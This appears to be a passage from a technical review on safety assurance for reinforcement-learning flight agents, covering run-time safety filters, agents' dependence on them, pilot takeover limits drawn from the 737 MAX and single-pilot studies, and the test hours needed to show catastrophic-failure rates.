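Auto GCAS also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. The Air Force's researchers developed a separate system, Auto ACAS, for that, and Shapiro reports that they then began to combine the two. The systems have to be coordinated because a 5 g climb away from the ground could take an F-16 into the path of another aircraft.

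## Is it better to train safety in, to add it afterwards, or to do both?

The experiments so far favour both penalising unsafe commands in training and keeping a safeguard running in flight. But the evidence is uneven. In the largest comparison, agents were trained to balance a pendulum and dock a spacecraft, and the best flight data come from a palm-sized quadrotor. It is less clear whether agents should also train with the safeguard switched on.

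### The case for each approach

People who want to train safety in argue that a limit works best when the agent plans around it. For example, an aircraft might be descending at 100 m/s, 325 metres above an altitude floor. An agent that has learned to respect the floor can level off with a steady pull of about 15 m/s², which the pilot feels as roughly 2.6 g. An agent that ignores the floor keeps diving until the barrier filter intervenes with a pull of between 4 and 5 g. Both aircraft stay above the floor, but the pilot is less likely to expect the filter's manoeuvre.

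Some good conduct, such as limiting time in jet wash or not startling the other pilot, is also hard to specify in a filter, which checks one command at a time against the aircraft's current state. A training objective can score a whole flight, so designers can at least try to train for such conduct. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) add a practical argument in *CBF-RL*, based on their work on humanoid robots. A filter has to act on noisy estimates of the robot's position, often with little computing power, so they prefer to use one only in simulation and have the agent learn from it there.

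The main argument for adding safety afterwards is that engineers can verify the safeguard once and then retrain the agent as often as they like. On the X-62A, such a safeguard let one team update its agents and fly them again within hours, according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory. A separate safeguard also means that the agent's reward does not have to trade safety against the task, which was the problem with So and Fan's penalised F-16 agents. *FAITH* (2026) describes a training method built on this separation, in which the task reward has no safety term and the agent learns to fly well with a safety filter active.

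A safety filter need not reduce performance, although this is a common objection to using one. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved this for a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe command and no safe one, when the same filter runs in training and in use. Such a filter passes safe commands unchanged, so the best safe agent behaves identically with or without it. Because only safe commands get through, no agent can score higher behind the filter than the best safe agent, so the best score with the filter equals the best safe score without it. One filter can also serve any number of agents, as long as the machine and its limits stay the same.

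The weak point is the need for a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues write that the standard exact method of computing one becomes impractical above about six continuous state variables, and So and Fan's F-16 had 17. In tests on a simulated wheeled robot, Oh and colleagues used two learned approximations instead. One relied on a network's estimate of which states were safe, and it allowed some breaches. The other simulated each proposed command followed by a backup manoeuvre, and accepted the command only if the robot could still reach a state known to be safe. It allowed no breaches in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the agents scored as well as unfiltered ones or better. The known safe state was standing still, which an aeroplane can't do in flight, although a steady climb well clear of terrain might serve the same purpose.

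The argument for doing both is that the safeguard has fewer chances to fail if training makes the agent need it less often. Suppose the safeguard fails once in 100,000 interventions. If the agent needs it ten times an hour, the combination fails about once in 10,000 hours. If training reduces that need to once in 10,000 hours, the combination fails about once in a billion hours. That is the limit for catastrophic failures, and neither training nor the safeguard could plausibly meet it alone.

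This calculation assumes that the safeguard is no more likely to fail in situations the agent gets wrong than in others. That assumption would be false if both used the same altimeter, or if the agent had learned to rely on the safeguard in difficult situations.

### How an agent comes to depend on its safeguard

Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the command that reaches the aircraft when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. With the safeguard running, the reward and the next state $s'$ depend only on $\phi(s,a)$, so the long-run value of proposing $a$ is

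$$Q(s,a) = r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,\big|\,s,\phi(s,a)\big]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from the next state. If the safeguard turns two different proposals into the same command, the two proposals have exactly the same value.

When the same aircraft is 175 metres above the floor and still descending at 100 m/s, the barrier filter requires an upward acceleration of at least 20 m/s². Whether the agent proposes −40 or −10, both of which would steepen the dive, or +15, the aircraft pulls up at 20. The agent experiences the same result each time, so training doesn't steer it towards a proposal that would be safe without the filter, and it may settle on any of them. If diving late also earns more reward, training will favour leaving the pull-up to the filter.

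The obvious repair is to charge the agent for being corrected:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a-\phi(s,a)\rVert^2$$

Now the agent receives a penalty of $900\alpha$ for proposing −10, $25\alpha$ for proposing +15, and none for proposing +20. It can therefore learn the right command before any limit is broken, which isn't possible with a penalty for breaches.

Some researchers don't regard an agent's dependence on its safeguard as a fault, because if the safeguard always runs in flight, it doesn't matter what the agent would do without it. Oh and colleagues take this view in their proof, as does *FAITH* in its method. In aviation, however, no single failure may be catastrophic. If an agent would fly into the ground as soon as its safeguard stopped working, losing the safeguard would be catastrophic, so the designers need a second one.

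### The 880-agent comparison

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough test of how safeguards affect training. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. The researchers had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning and found that the comparisons were often unfair. Some, for example, gave the "safe" agents easier starting positions or tuned the settings only for them. When the researchers removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

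The researchers trained 880 agents on three tasks, none of which involved an aircraft. In the first, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a small spacecraft had to approach another and arrive slowly enough to dock. The main limit in the docking tasks was a maximum speed, which fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres as the craft got closer.

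Four kinds of safeguard enforced the limits in the docking task. Two switched to a backup controller, and two were barrier filters. Each type had an "explicit" version, which used a formula for the safe set written in advance, and an "implicit" version, which simulated the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the craft safe. The pendulum task used only an implicit switch.

Hamilton and colleagues trained each agent with one of two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from commands the current policy has just chosen, while soft actor-critic (SAC) stores and reuses old experience. For each algorithm, they compared up to five training methods, with ten agents for each combination, and then tested every agent 100 times with the safeguard on and 100 times with it off. They recorded the return, the success rate, the length of each run, and the number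 of interventions or breaches. The table gives the PPO results for two-dimensional docking with the two switches.

| Training method | Implicit switch: success with / without it | Breaches per run without it | Explicit switch: success with / without it | Breaches per run without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 73% / 27% | 144 | 60% / 47% | 132 |
| No safeguard, penalty for breaches | 91% / 93% | 1 | 67% / 68% | 1 |
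| Safeguard, no penalty | 92% / 34% | 148 | 85% / 83% | 155 |
| Safeguard, penalty for interventions | 73% / 46% | 148 | 88% / 89% | 1 |
| Safeguard, corrected command recorded | 2% / 0% | 90 | 0% / 0% | 18 |

(The last row has fewer breaches only because those runs ended early.)

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes come to depend on the safeguard. This varied between agents that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Dependence was more common with PPO and less likely when interventions were penalised. The most reliable method overall was to train with a penalty for breaches and no safeguard. Where training itself has to be safe, for instance on real hardware, they recommend a safeguard with a penalty for interventions. They also conclude that a good reward matters more than a safeguard during training, and that training with explicit switches produces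 the best agents.

Their evidence for dependence is weaker than it appears. They count an agent as dependent if its return and success fall sharply when the safeguard is off, and they state that this can happen only to agents that trained with one. But in the first row of the table, the success rate of agents that had never trained with a safeguard fell from 73% to 27%. Their training had given them no reason to obey the speed limit, so they broke it when no safeguard stopped them. Much of the fall in the third row probably has the same cause. The tests also deducted points for speeding, even from agents that had trained without that deduction, which exaggerates the fall in returns.

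The barrier filters give clearer evidence. Agents trained with the explicit filter but no penalty succeeded in 96% of runs with the filter and 23% without it. Agents trained with neither filter nor penalty succeeded in 61% of runs with the filter and 37% without it. The drop in percentage points was three times as large for the agents trained with the filter, so they do seem to have come to rely on it.

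Small differences between methods in this study deserve little weight. The study had four groups of ten penalty-only agents, one group for each kind of safeguard. All of these agents trained without a safeguard, so the groups should have performed similarly when tested without one. They succeeded in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of runs. Since groups trained in the same way differed by as much as 25 points, a gap of 15 or 20 points between two methods may be due to chance.

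The other two parts of the study are less informative. On the pendulum, most agents hardly ever triggered the safeguard, so they had little chance to become dependent on it. In docking, agents trained with SAC rarely succeeded under any method, partly because the reward values were chosen for PPO.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the docking tasks, the agent lost 0.001 points for an intervention and at least 0.1 for a speeding breach, and earned 1 for a successful docking. Agents in the penalised group needed the implicit switch an average of 108 times per run. This lost them only about a tenth of a point, so it isn't surprising that they went on using it.

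The explicit switch may have produced better results because it let the craft go slightly over the speed limit. With that switch on, unpenalised agents still scored about −22. Their 242 interventions per run account for only a quarter of a point, so the craft must have been slightly over the limit on most of those steps. Penalised agents would then have received the larger penalty for speeding as well as the tiny one for interventions. Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty for later work.

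Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested this directly in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained PPO agents to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight, with limits on position, speed and tilt that the ideal path would slightly exceed. They used a predictive safety filter, which plans a short way ahead and changes a command if it can't find a safe path onwards. Some agents trained without the filter and received a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each breach of the limits. Others trained with it, received a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared size of each correction, and began every flight from a state that the filter could keep safe. The highest possible return was 250, and the roughness column shows how quickly the commands changed.

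| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Roughness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| No filter, $\beta=0.1$ | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| No filter, $\beta=1$ | 199 | 207 | 3.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Filter, $\alpha=100$ | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

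The first row shows what can happen when engineers add a filter to an agent trained without one. The return fell by a tenth, and the commands were the roughest in the table because the agent kept pushing against the limits that the filter enforced.

The agents that trained with the filter and a small penalty flew well with the filter but could barely follow the path without it. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 almost eliminated this dependence and halved the roughness, but reduced the return by about 3 points. At 100, the agent became more cautious than necessary. Penalizing interventions therefore works, but only within a range of penalty sizes that has to be found by experiment.

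No agent broke any limits with the filter on, but even those trained with large penalties broke some once it was off. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore sensibly advise against ever removing the filter.

Their figures also show that a simple penalty can work almost as well as training with the filter. Agents that trained without the filter and were penalised 0.1 per breach scored 210 when the filter was added later, against 214 for the best agents trained with it. Scores within each group varied by about 14. In flights of a real quadrotor, always with the filter on, agents trained with a breach penalty achieved a return of 312 out of 375. The best filter-trained agents reached 316 but flew less smoothly, and agents with no penalty achieved 264. Most of the benefit seems to come from including the limits in training in some form. Running the filter during training improves performance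 a little and makes learning much safer. In simulation, it cut breaches from 83% of training steps to 0.2%.

That matters if the agent learns on a real aircraft, but much less if it learns in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. The filter also made each simulated training step take about five times as long, though the agents needed far fewer steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) reports that training with the filter usually takes longer than training without it and adding it at the end.

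### Recording the corrected command

Another remedy is to store the command that the aircraft actually carried out, as if the agent had chosen it. In the docking experiments, PPO agents trained this way had success rates at or near zero. On the pendulum, they lasted only 65 of the 200 steps when run without the safeguard, while SAC agents trained the same way did as well as any others.

The difference probably lies in how the algorithms learn. PPO adjusts its policy by comparing how likely the new and old versions are to choose each recorded command, so the recorded commands must be ones the policy chose. A correction may be a command it would almost never have chosen. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues state that algorithms of this type must store the agent's own proposal. SAC has no such requirement. Hamilton and colleagues instead suggest that the interventions kept PPO agents from exploring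 alternatives near the limits.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed command, because otherwise the critic attributes outcomes to commands that were never carried out. This is sound for the critic, but it doesn't stop the agent from depending on the safeguard. If the records contain only the pull-up at 20 m/s², the critic has no example of what the proposed dive would have done, so its estimate for the dive is a guess.

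A third remedy supplies the missing example by having the safeguard simulate the rejected command and adding the predicted result to the training data alongside the real one. Hamilton and colleagues describe this method but had not yet tested it, and at the time it was limited to algorithms that can reuse stored experience, such as SAC. It looks promising for aircraft because an implicit safeguard already runs the necessary simulation, though the predicted results would be only as accurate as the safeguard's model.

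Designers can also place the safeguard before the agent, so that the agent chooses from a list of safe commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls this preemptive shielding. The safeguard then makes no corrections that the reward could fail to reflect. But the agent never learns why the commands left off the list are unsafe, and it can't fly without the list.

### Newer results and the evidence from aircraft

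Yang and colleagues combined a barrier filter with a penalty during training, then compared the combination with each part alone. The penalty grew with how far a command missed the barrier condition, and a second, capped term grew with the size of the filter's correction. A simulated robot had to cross a field of obstacles in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
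|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, agents trained with only the filter did worse than agents trained with neither the filter nor the penalty. This is better evidence of dependence than the docking results with a switch, because the comparison agents had never trained with a filter. Without the filter, agents trained with both did less than one point better than agents trained with the penalty alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 1,000 runs. The difference grew to about four points when the researchers disturbed the robot's motion at random.

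Yang and colleagues present their training method as a way to operate without a filter, and a humanoid robot trained with it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. However, their table shows that leaving the filter on reduced failures from about 7% to 1%, which supports keeping it on in an aircraft.

Some recent work suggests that agents can learn to avoid interventions without a separate penalty for them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes an agent that steers a drifting car. The filter changed the agent's commands heavily early in training but made few corrections later. In those early runs the car still strayed far enough from its path to end the run, so relying on the filter already reduced the agent's reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also reports that agents trained behind a filter learn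 to cooperate with it and avoid unnecessary overrides. An agent is therefore most likely to depend on a safeguard when interventions don't reduce its reward. A very good safeguard may encourage dependence more than a clumsy one, because clumsy interventions disrupt the task.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) disagrees with Hamilton and colleagues about the relative importance of the reward. Its agents decided how to control a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor, and how long to wait between commands. When the researchers removed the safeguard and the penalty attached to it, the remaining reward did not make up for them, and by one measure the quadrotor's state strayed three times as far. Because they removed both at once, the result can't show which of the two the agents needed.

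Work on larger aircraft has not separated the two either. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Feith (2020) added a safety layer to a controller that learns during flight, to keep the aircraft inside a set flight envelope. In three experiments on a detailed simulation of the Cessna Citation II, the controller failed less often with the layer than without it and was less sensitive to its settings. A controller that is still learning in the air needs such a layer, so the question of whether it depends on the layer hardly arises. In *Shielded reinforcement learning for flight control*, a later thesis under the same supervisor, Gatti (2023) studied shielding.

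*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) applies shielding to the climb, descent and speed of a simulated hypersonic vehicle. The agent may choose only commands that keep the vehicle inside its safe set, both during and after training. The method stores its values in a table, which requires dividing the possible states into a finite number of cells. This is manageable for motion in one vertical plane, but a dogfight involves many variables, and the number of cells grows very quickly with each one added.

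### An experiment for aircraft

Researchers could compare the approaches properly using a simulated F-16 with an altitude floor and a second aircraft flown by a human. They would train four groups of agents, one with a penalty, one with a safeguard, one with both and one with neither. They would need to test several penalty sizes, because the quadrotor results changed completely between penalties of 1 and 10. They would also need more than ten agents per group, because identical groups differed so much in docking.

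Each agent would then fly with the safeguard on, with it off, and with it working badly, for example with half a second of delay or the wrong aircraft weight. The last condition is the most realistic, because a safeguard in service is more likely to be slightly wrong than absent. An agent that relies on the safeguard might also do unexpected harm in that condition. The researchers would count breaches and interventions, measure how hard and how suddenly the aircraft pulled, and test how well the other pilot could predict the agent's movements.

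If agents trained with only a penalty did as well as the others once the safeguard was added, developers could keep training and the safeguard completely separate, which would simplify certification. Running the safeguard during training would be justified if agents trained behind it needed fewer interventions, were easier to predict, and did no worse when it was faulty. If agents trained without a penalty coped as well as the others with a faulty safeguard, there would be much less reason to worry that agents come to depend on it.

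The best agents from each group could then fly the X-62A with an imaginary floor set several thousand feet above the real ground. With a pilot on board and the aircraft's own protections still running, the team could switch off the safeguard for that floor in flight and count how often each agent descended through the floor.

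## Can the pilot be counted on as the last safeguard?

The Have Leash plan and the X-62A flights both rely on a safety pilot if everything else fails. A pilot is a useful safeguard against trouble that builds over tens of seconds and is easy to see. But in close combat, an agent could put two aircraft on course for an unavoidable collision in less than three seconds, which is too fast for a pilot who isn't expecting it.

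### The five steps of a takeover

A pilot who takes over has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, act on the controls and recover the aircraft. The available timings come from different failures in different aircraft, so we can't simply add them up, but they suggest which steps are slow.

Pilots can take longest to notice a problem when no alarm sounds. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites a simulation study in which pilots needed an average of 90 seconds to detect that the colleague beside them was incapacitated. An agent that fails without an alarm poses a similar problem, because the aircraft keeps flying and looks normal for a while. It also matters how obvious the failure is. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997), a study for the FAA, examined pilots' responses to eight autopilot malfunctions,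 some obvious, such as runaway trim, and others subtle, such as a slowly drifting pitch sensor.

Pilots take longer to understand an event and decide what to do when it surprises them. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* describes a simulator experiment in which eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots faced a stall, a sudden wind change near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones they had practised, but they responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less well when the emergencies came as a surprise. In another simulator experiment, reported in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more severely startled were slower at a second task, listening for sounds. That link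 did not hold when the researchers compared whole scenarios, so workload and other differences also matter.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes a flight recording that shows how long a captain took to act in a real emergency on an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX. Software trimmed the aircraft nose-down for 9 seconds, and the captain began to counter it about 3 seconds after it stopped. The first corrective trim therefore came about 12 seconds after the fault appeared, and it undid only part of the movement. This delay is from one captain on one flight and is not an average.

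Recovery depends on the aircraft as well as the pilot. The diving aircraft in the altitude-floor example would need another 2.5 seconds and 125 metres to recover after the pilot had responded correctly.

### How much time a close pass leaves

In nose-to-nose engagements, the US Air Force flew the X-62A to within 2,000 feet of a piloted F-16 "at 1,200 miles per hour" (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was the closing speed (1,760 feet a second), two aircraft 2,000 feet apart and heading straight for each other would meet in about 1.1 seconds. If each aircraft was flying that fast, they would meet in about 0.6 seconds.

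The published accounts don't settle whether 1,200 mph was the speed of each jet or the speed at which they closed on each other. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) gives 1,200 mph as the speed of the jets, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew at Mach 2. Both figures may come from a remark by Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen of the Test Pilot School, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The remark does not specify whose speed she meant. A closing speed seems more likely, because the X-62A flew at just over 550 mph on a later flight described in Copp's *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (2024), and two aircraft at about 600 mph each would close at 1,200 mph.

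The 1.1 seconds applies when the agent is already pointing its aircraft at the other one. Suppose instead that two jets, each flying at 600 mph, will pass 2,000 feet apart if both hold their course, but the agent flying one of them wrongly starts an 8 g turn towards the other's path. With the worst timing, the pilot would have to start reversing the turn within about 2.9 seconds to avoid a collision, and within about 2.5 seconds to leave 500 feet between the aircraft. These limits assume the aircraft can switch instantly to an 8 g turn the other way, but rolling into that turn uses up some of the time. The pilot would also need to tell the wrong turn from an ordinary combat manoeuvre, which may begin in the same way.

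Aircraft closing at 1,200 mph get a mile nearer to each other every three seconds. A pilot who takes 12 seconds to respond would have to start responding when they were four miles apart. Formation flight can leave more time, even though the aircraft are much closer together. In the Have Leash plan, a wingman 100 feet from the lead and closing at 10 feet a second would take 10 seconds to cover the gap.

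### The 737 MAX: an assumed response

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented recent case of a design that relied on pilots to respond in a particular way. The system at fault, MCAS, was conventional code with fixed rules, not learned software. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and one angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading, MCAS trimmed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. If the pilots countered this with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later.

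A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on three flights. A Lion Air crew landed safely, but the next crew to fly the same aircraft crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The NTSB's account lets us compare these flights with Boeing's assumptions at each step of the takeover.

| Step | What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
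| Notice | The moving trim wheel, the flight path or heavier controls would make the fault obvious | All three crews countered the trim, but they also had a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude |
| Understand | Pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser | The trim came in bursts, and the first Lion Air crew identified it only after several of them |
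| Decide | Pilots would follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure | The first crew switched off the trim motor, turned it back on, then switched it off again |
| Act | Pilots would trim immediately to relieve the forces on the controls | The Ethiopian captain began about 12 seconds after the first burst started and only partly countered it |
| Recover | The control column or the trim would return the aircraft to level flight | The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor but still had to pull continuously to stay level |

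The second Lion Air crew countered more than 20 bursts in six minutes before they stopped countering them fully. On the Ethiopian flight, the recording suggests that the crew turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then trimmed the nose down once more. The crews plainly noticed a problem and acted. The assumptions failed mainly in what happened between noticing and acting, and after the crews had acted.

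Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the faulty sensor or the other warnings it would cause. Based on the response it assumed from pilots, Boeing classed an unwanted activation as "major", which lowered the standard the equipment had to meet. The limit for a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times stricter, and no single fault, such as one bad sensor, may cause such a failure.

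In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first would require Boeing, and the second the makers of other large US airliners, to consider every alert that might accompany a fault whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. Where pilots might respond differently, the manufacturers would have to change the design, procedures or training. The third asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. The other four called for methods of testing assumptions about pilots, rules that require those methods, standards for displays that show pilots which action to take first, and a requirement to install such displays. The NTSB emphasised that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations.

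A learned agent could create the same difficulty. A faulty sensor might make the agent fly strangely and also set off several warnings at once. A takeover test in which the agent misbehaves but every other instrument works normally would leave out those warnings, as Boeing's simulator did.

### Why better automation gets less attention

Pilots tend to monitor automation less closely as it improves. Suppose an agent needs a takeover once every ten hours. A pilot who flies with it 200 hours a year takes over about twenty times a year and learns to recognise the early signs. If the agent improves until it needs help once in 10,000 hours, the pilot can expect one takeover in fifty years. Checking the agent then almost never reveals anything, while other work brings immediate benefits, so the pilot's attention shifts to that work. Psychologists call this *complacency*, although it is a fairly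 natural response to experience.

This can cancel out much of the improvement. If the pilot misses one takeover in a thousand with the first agent, the combination fails once in 10,000 hours. If the pilot misses half of them with the second agent, it fails once in 20,000 hours. Making the agent a thousand times more reliable has then made the aircraft only twice as safe. These miss rates are invented to illustrate why designers can't assume that the pilot's performance stays constant as the agent improves.

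DARPA's ACE programme makes it harder to rely on the pilot as the last safeguard. Its goal is for pilots to command a mission while the agent flies, and its researchers treat it as a sign of trust when pilots check on the agent less. A pilot who has been looking at a map also needs time to work out where the aircraft is before taking over.

Some evidence points the other way. *Effects of Manual and Autopilot Control on Mental Workload and Vigilance* (Masalonis, Duley and Parasuraman, 1999) reports a simulator experiment in which an autopilot reduced non-pilots' workload and made them quicker to notice a frozen attitude indicator. This suggests that automation can free attention for other instruments, but the autopilot in the experiment was working properly, whereas a safety pilot has to catch the failure of the automation itself.

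A learned agent may also give the pilot fewer cues that something is wrong. Pilots know what a conventional autopilot should do next, such as level off at the selected altitude, so they can notice when it doesn't. The autopilot can also warn them when it detects a broken part. When a trained network meets an unfamiliar situation, there is no broken part to detect, and a wrong command can be as smooth as a right one. The network's manoeuvres also vary too much for the pilot to compare them with a standard pattern. A display of the agent's next move, like the one SoarTech built, would help if the forecast was accurate. A run-time safeguard can provide another cue, because the pilot can see from more frequent interventions that the agent is getting into difficulty.

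### Flying with fewer pilots

Civil aviation has closely studied what a pilot contributes by checking someone else's work. Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly a large airliner in cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. They proposed that better automation would make up for the absent pilot. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study whether the arrangement could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit.

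Their conclusion, which Rutten and colleagues reported in 2025, is that equivalent safety cannot currently be demonstrated. Three problems weighed most heavily:

- **Incapacitation:** sensors that track the eyes, heart or brain do not yet detect an incapacitated pilot as dependably as a colleague does, especially when the impairment is partial.
- **Sleep:** a pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure kept that pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants in one set of trials found this hard to obey.
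- **Cross-checking:** nobody sees a lone pilot's mistakes. In one simulated scenario, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned.

Some results were more favourable. One simulator study found no effect of sleepiness on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, and crews handled an engine fire equally well with or without the interruption. But few pilots took part, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers had also withheld details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how much those systems would help. They did not show that the arrangement must be less safe. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends flying large airliners with a single pilot.

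A sleeping pilot cannot respond in time to anything urgent. When a lone pilot supervises a learned agent, nobody else is there to catch the mistake if the pilot wrongly takes over or wrongly leaves the agent in control.

### Giving the pilot enough time

Test teams can answer many of these objections by leaving more room. For an agent descending at speed $w$ towards the ground, the height the pilot needs is

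$$H = wT + \frac{w^2}{2a}$$

where $T$ is the time from the start of the fault to the pilot's pull-up and $a$ is the upward acceleration. At 100 m/s, with $a$ at 40 m/s², a pilot who responds in 3 seconds needs 425 metres. One who responds in 12 seconds needs 1,325 metres, or about 4,300 feet. An imaginary floor several thousand feet above the real ground can therefore make the pilot a credible backup. The team should choose $T$ to suit the slowest pilots it expects, because a margin based on the average response would be too small for about half of them.

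Hobbs and colleagues describe similar margins in the test aircraft, which confine experiments to part of the flight envelope so that the safety pilot has room to recover. In some tests the lead aircraft can be a computer simulation, so the wingman cannot collide with it.

The aircraft's automatic monitor disconnects the agent at the edge of that envelope, so the pilot doesn't have to notice the fault and decide to intervene, but still has to fly the recovery. An automatic system can also manoeuvre the aircraft itself. In September 2024 tests reported in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), an automatic filter kept the X-62A within its limits at all 14 test points, even when the pilot deliberately challenged them.

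Wide safety margins interfere with close combat because the aircraft have to fly near each other. A rule that kept them four miles apart would give a slow pilot time to respond, but it would also make it impossible to test a dogfight. An automatic system therefore has to prevent the fastest collisions.

### When a safety case can count the pilot

A *safety case* is the documented argument that a system is safe enough. FAA guidance has long let manufacturers assume in that argument that pilots will respond correctly, partly on condition that the manufacturers design the controls, monitoring and warnings to minimise mistakes. How much a safety case should rely on pilots is harder to justify. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

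Small experiments can't establish how likely pilots are to catch an agent's errors. Eighteen correct responses out of eighteen are consistent, at 95% confidence, with pilots failing up to about 15% of the time. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 surprise takeovers without a failure. If an agent made a potentially catastrophic error once in 100,000 hours, the pilot would have to catch all but one in 10,000 of those errors to reduce the rate of uncaught errors to one in a billion hours.

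A designer can reasonably give the pilot limited credit if a clear alert requires only one simple action, such as pressing a disconnect switch, and ordinary pilots have responded in time in surprise tests. The pilot must also be able to recover the aircraft from the state it will be in by the time they respond. The table applies these conditions to a piloted test aircraft.

| Agent's error | Time for the pilot to respond | Credit for the pilot |
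|---|---|---|
| Flies towards the edge of the test area, 3 nautical miles away at 360 knots | About 30 seconds, less the time to turn | Yes, with a boundary alert |
| Dives at 100 m/s from 1,500 metres above the ground | About 14 seconds before the last possible pull-up | Only with a clear alert and strong test results |
| Drifts slowly into danger without any alert | Depends on when the pilot notices | No, until designers add an alert |
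| Turns towards an aircraft due to pass 2,000 feet away | Less than 3 seconds | No |
| Pulls so hard that the pilot passes out | None | No |

Where the table gives no credit for the pilot, the agent and its automatic safeguards have to meet the safety requirement without relying on the pilot, although the pilot may still save the aircraft.

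## Can testing or mathematical proof show that the trained network is safe?

Where the pilot can't respond in time, the aircraft's safety depends on the agent and its automatic safeguards. Engineers can test the agent by flying it, in the air or in a simulator, and counting its failures. They can also treat the network as a mathematical function and prove that it has certain properties. Neither method can yet show that a combat agent meets the one-in-a-billion limit, but testing can show how often the agent needs its safeguard, and proof can rule out some errors completely.

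### Three billion hours

Suppose an agent fails $p$ times per flight hour on average. The chance that it gets through $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-pT}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, testers need a failure-free run so long that an agent with rate $p$ would manage it at most 5% of the time:

$$e^{-pT} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

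Demonstrating a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion, it takes three billion hours, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion. If engineers retrain the agent to fix that failure, the count restarts from zero because the network weights have changed. Hobbs and colleagues cite a higher estimate of hundreds of billions of hours for conventional verification of an autonomous controller.

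The formula also assumes that test hours resemble hours in service. Because a trained network repeats its mistakes whenever the same situation recurs, $p$ is the rate at which the agent encounters situations it gets wrong. An agent could fly without failure over a quiet test range and still fail every week in busier airspace.

### What simulated hours can show

A simulator seems to offer a way out. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in about four months. But they would measure the failure rate in the simulator. For the real aircraft, the best available bound is roughly

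$$p_{flight} \le p_{sim} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how often, per hour, real flight produces a situation that the simulator gets wrong in a way that matters. If that happens once in a million hours, no amount of simulation can bring the bound below one in a million. Measuring $\varepsilon$ requires comparisons with real flights, and by the same $3/p$ rule, it would take three million flight hours to show directly that $\varepsilon$ is below one in a million.

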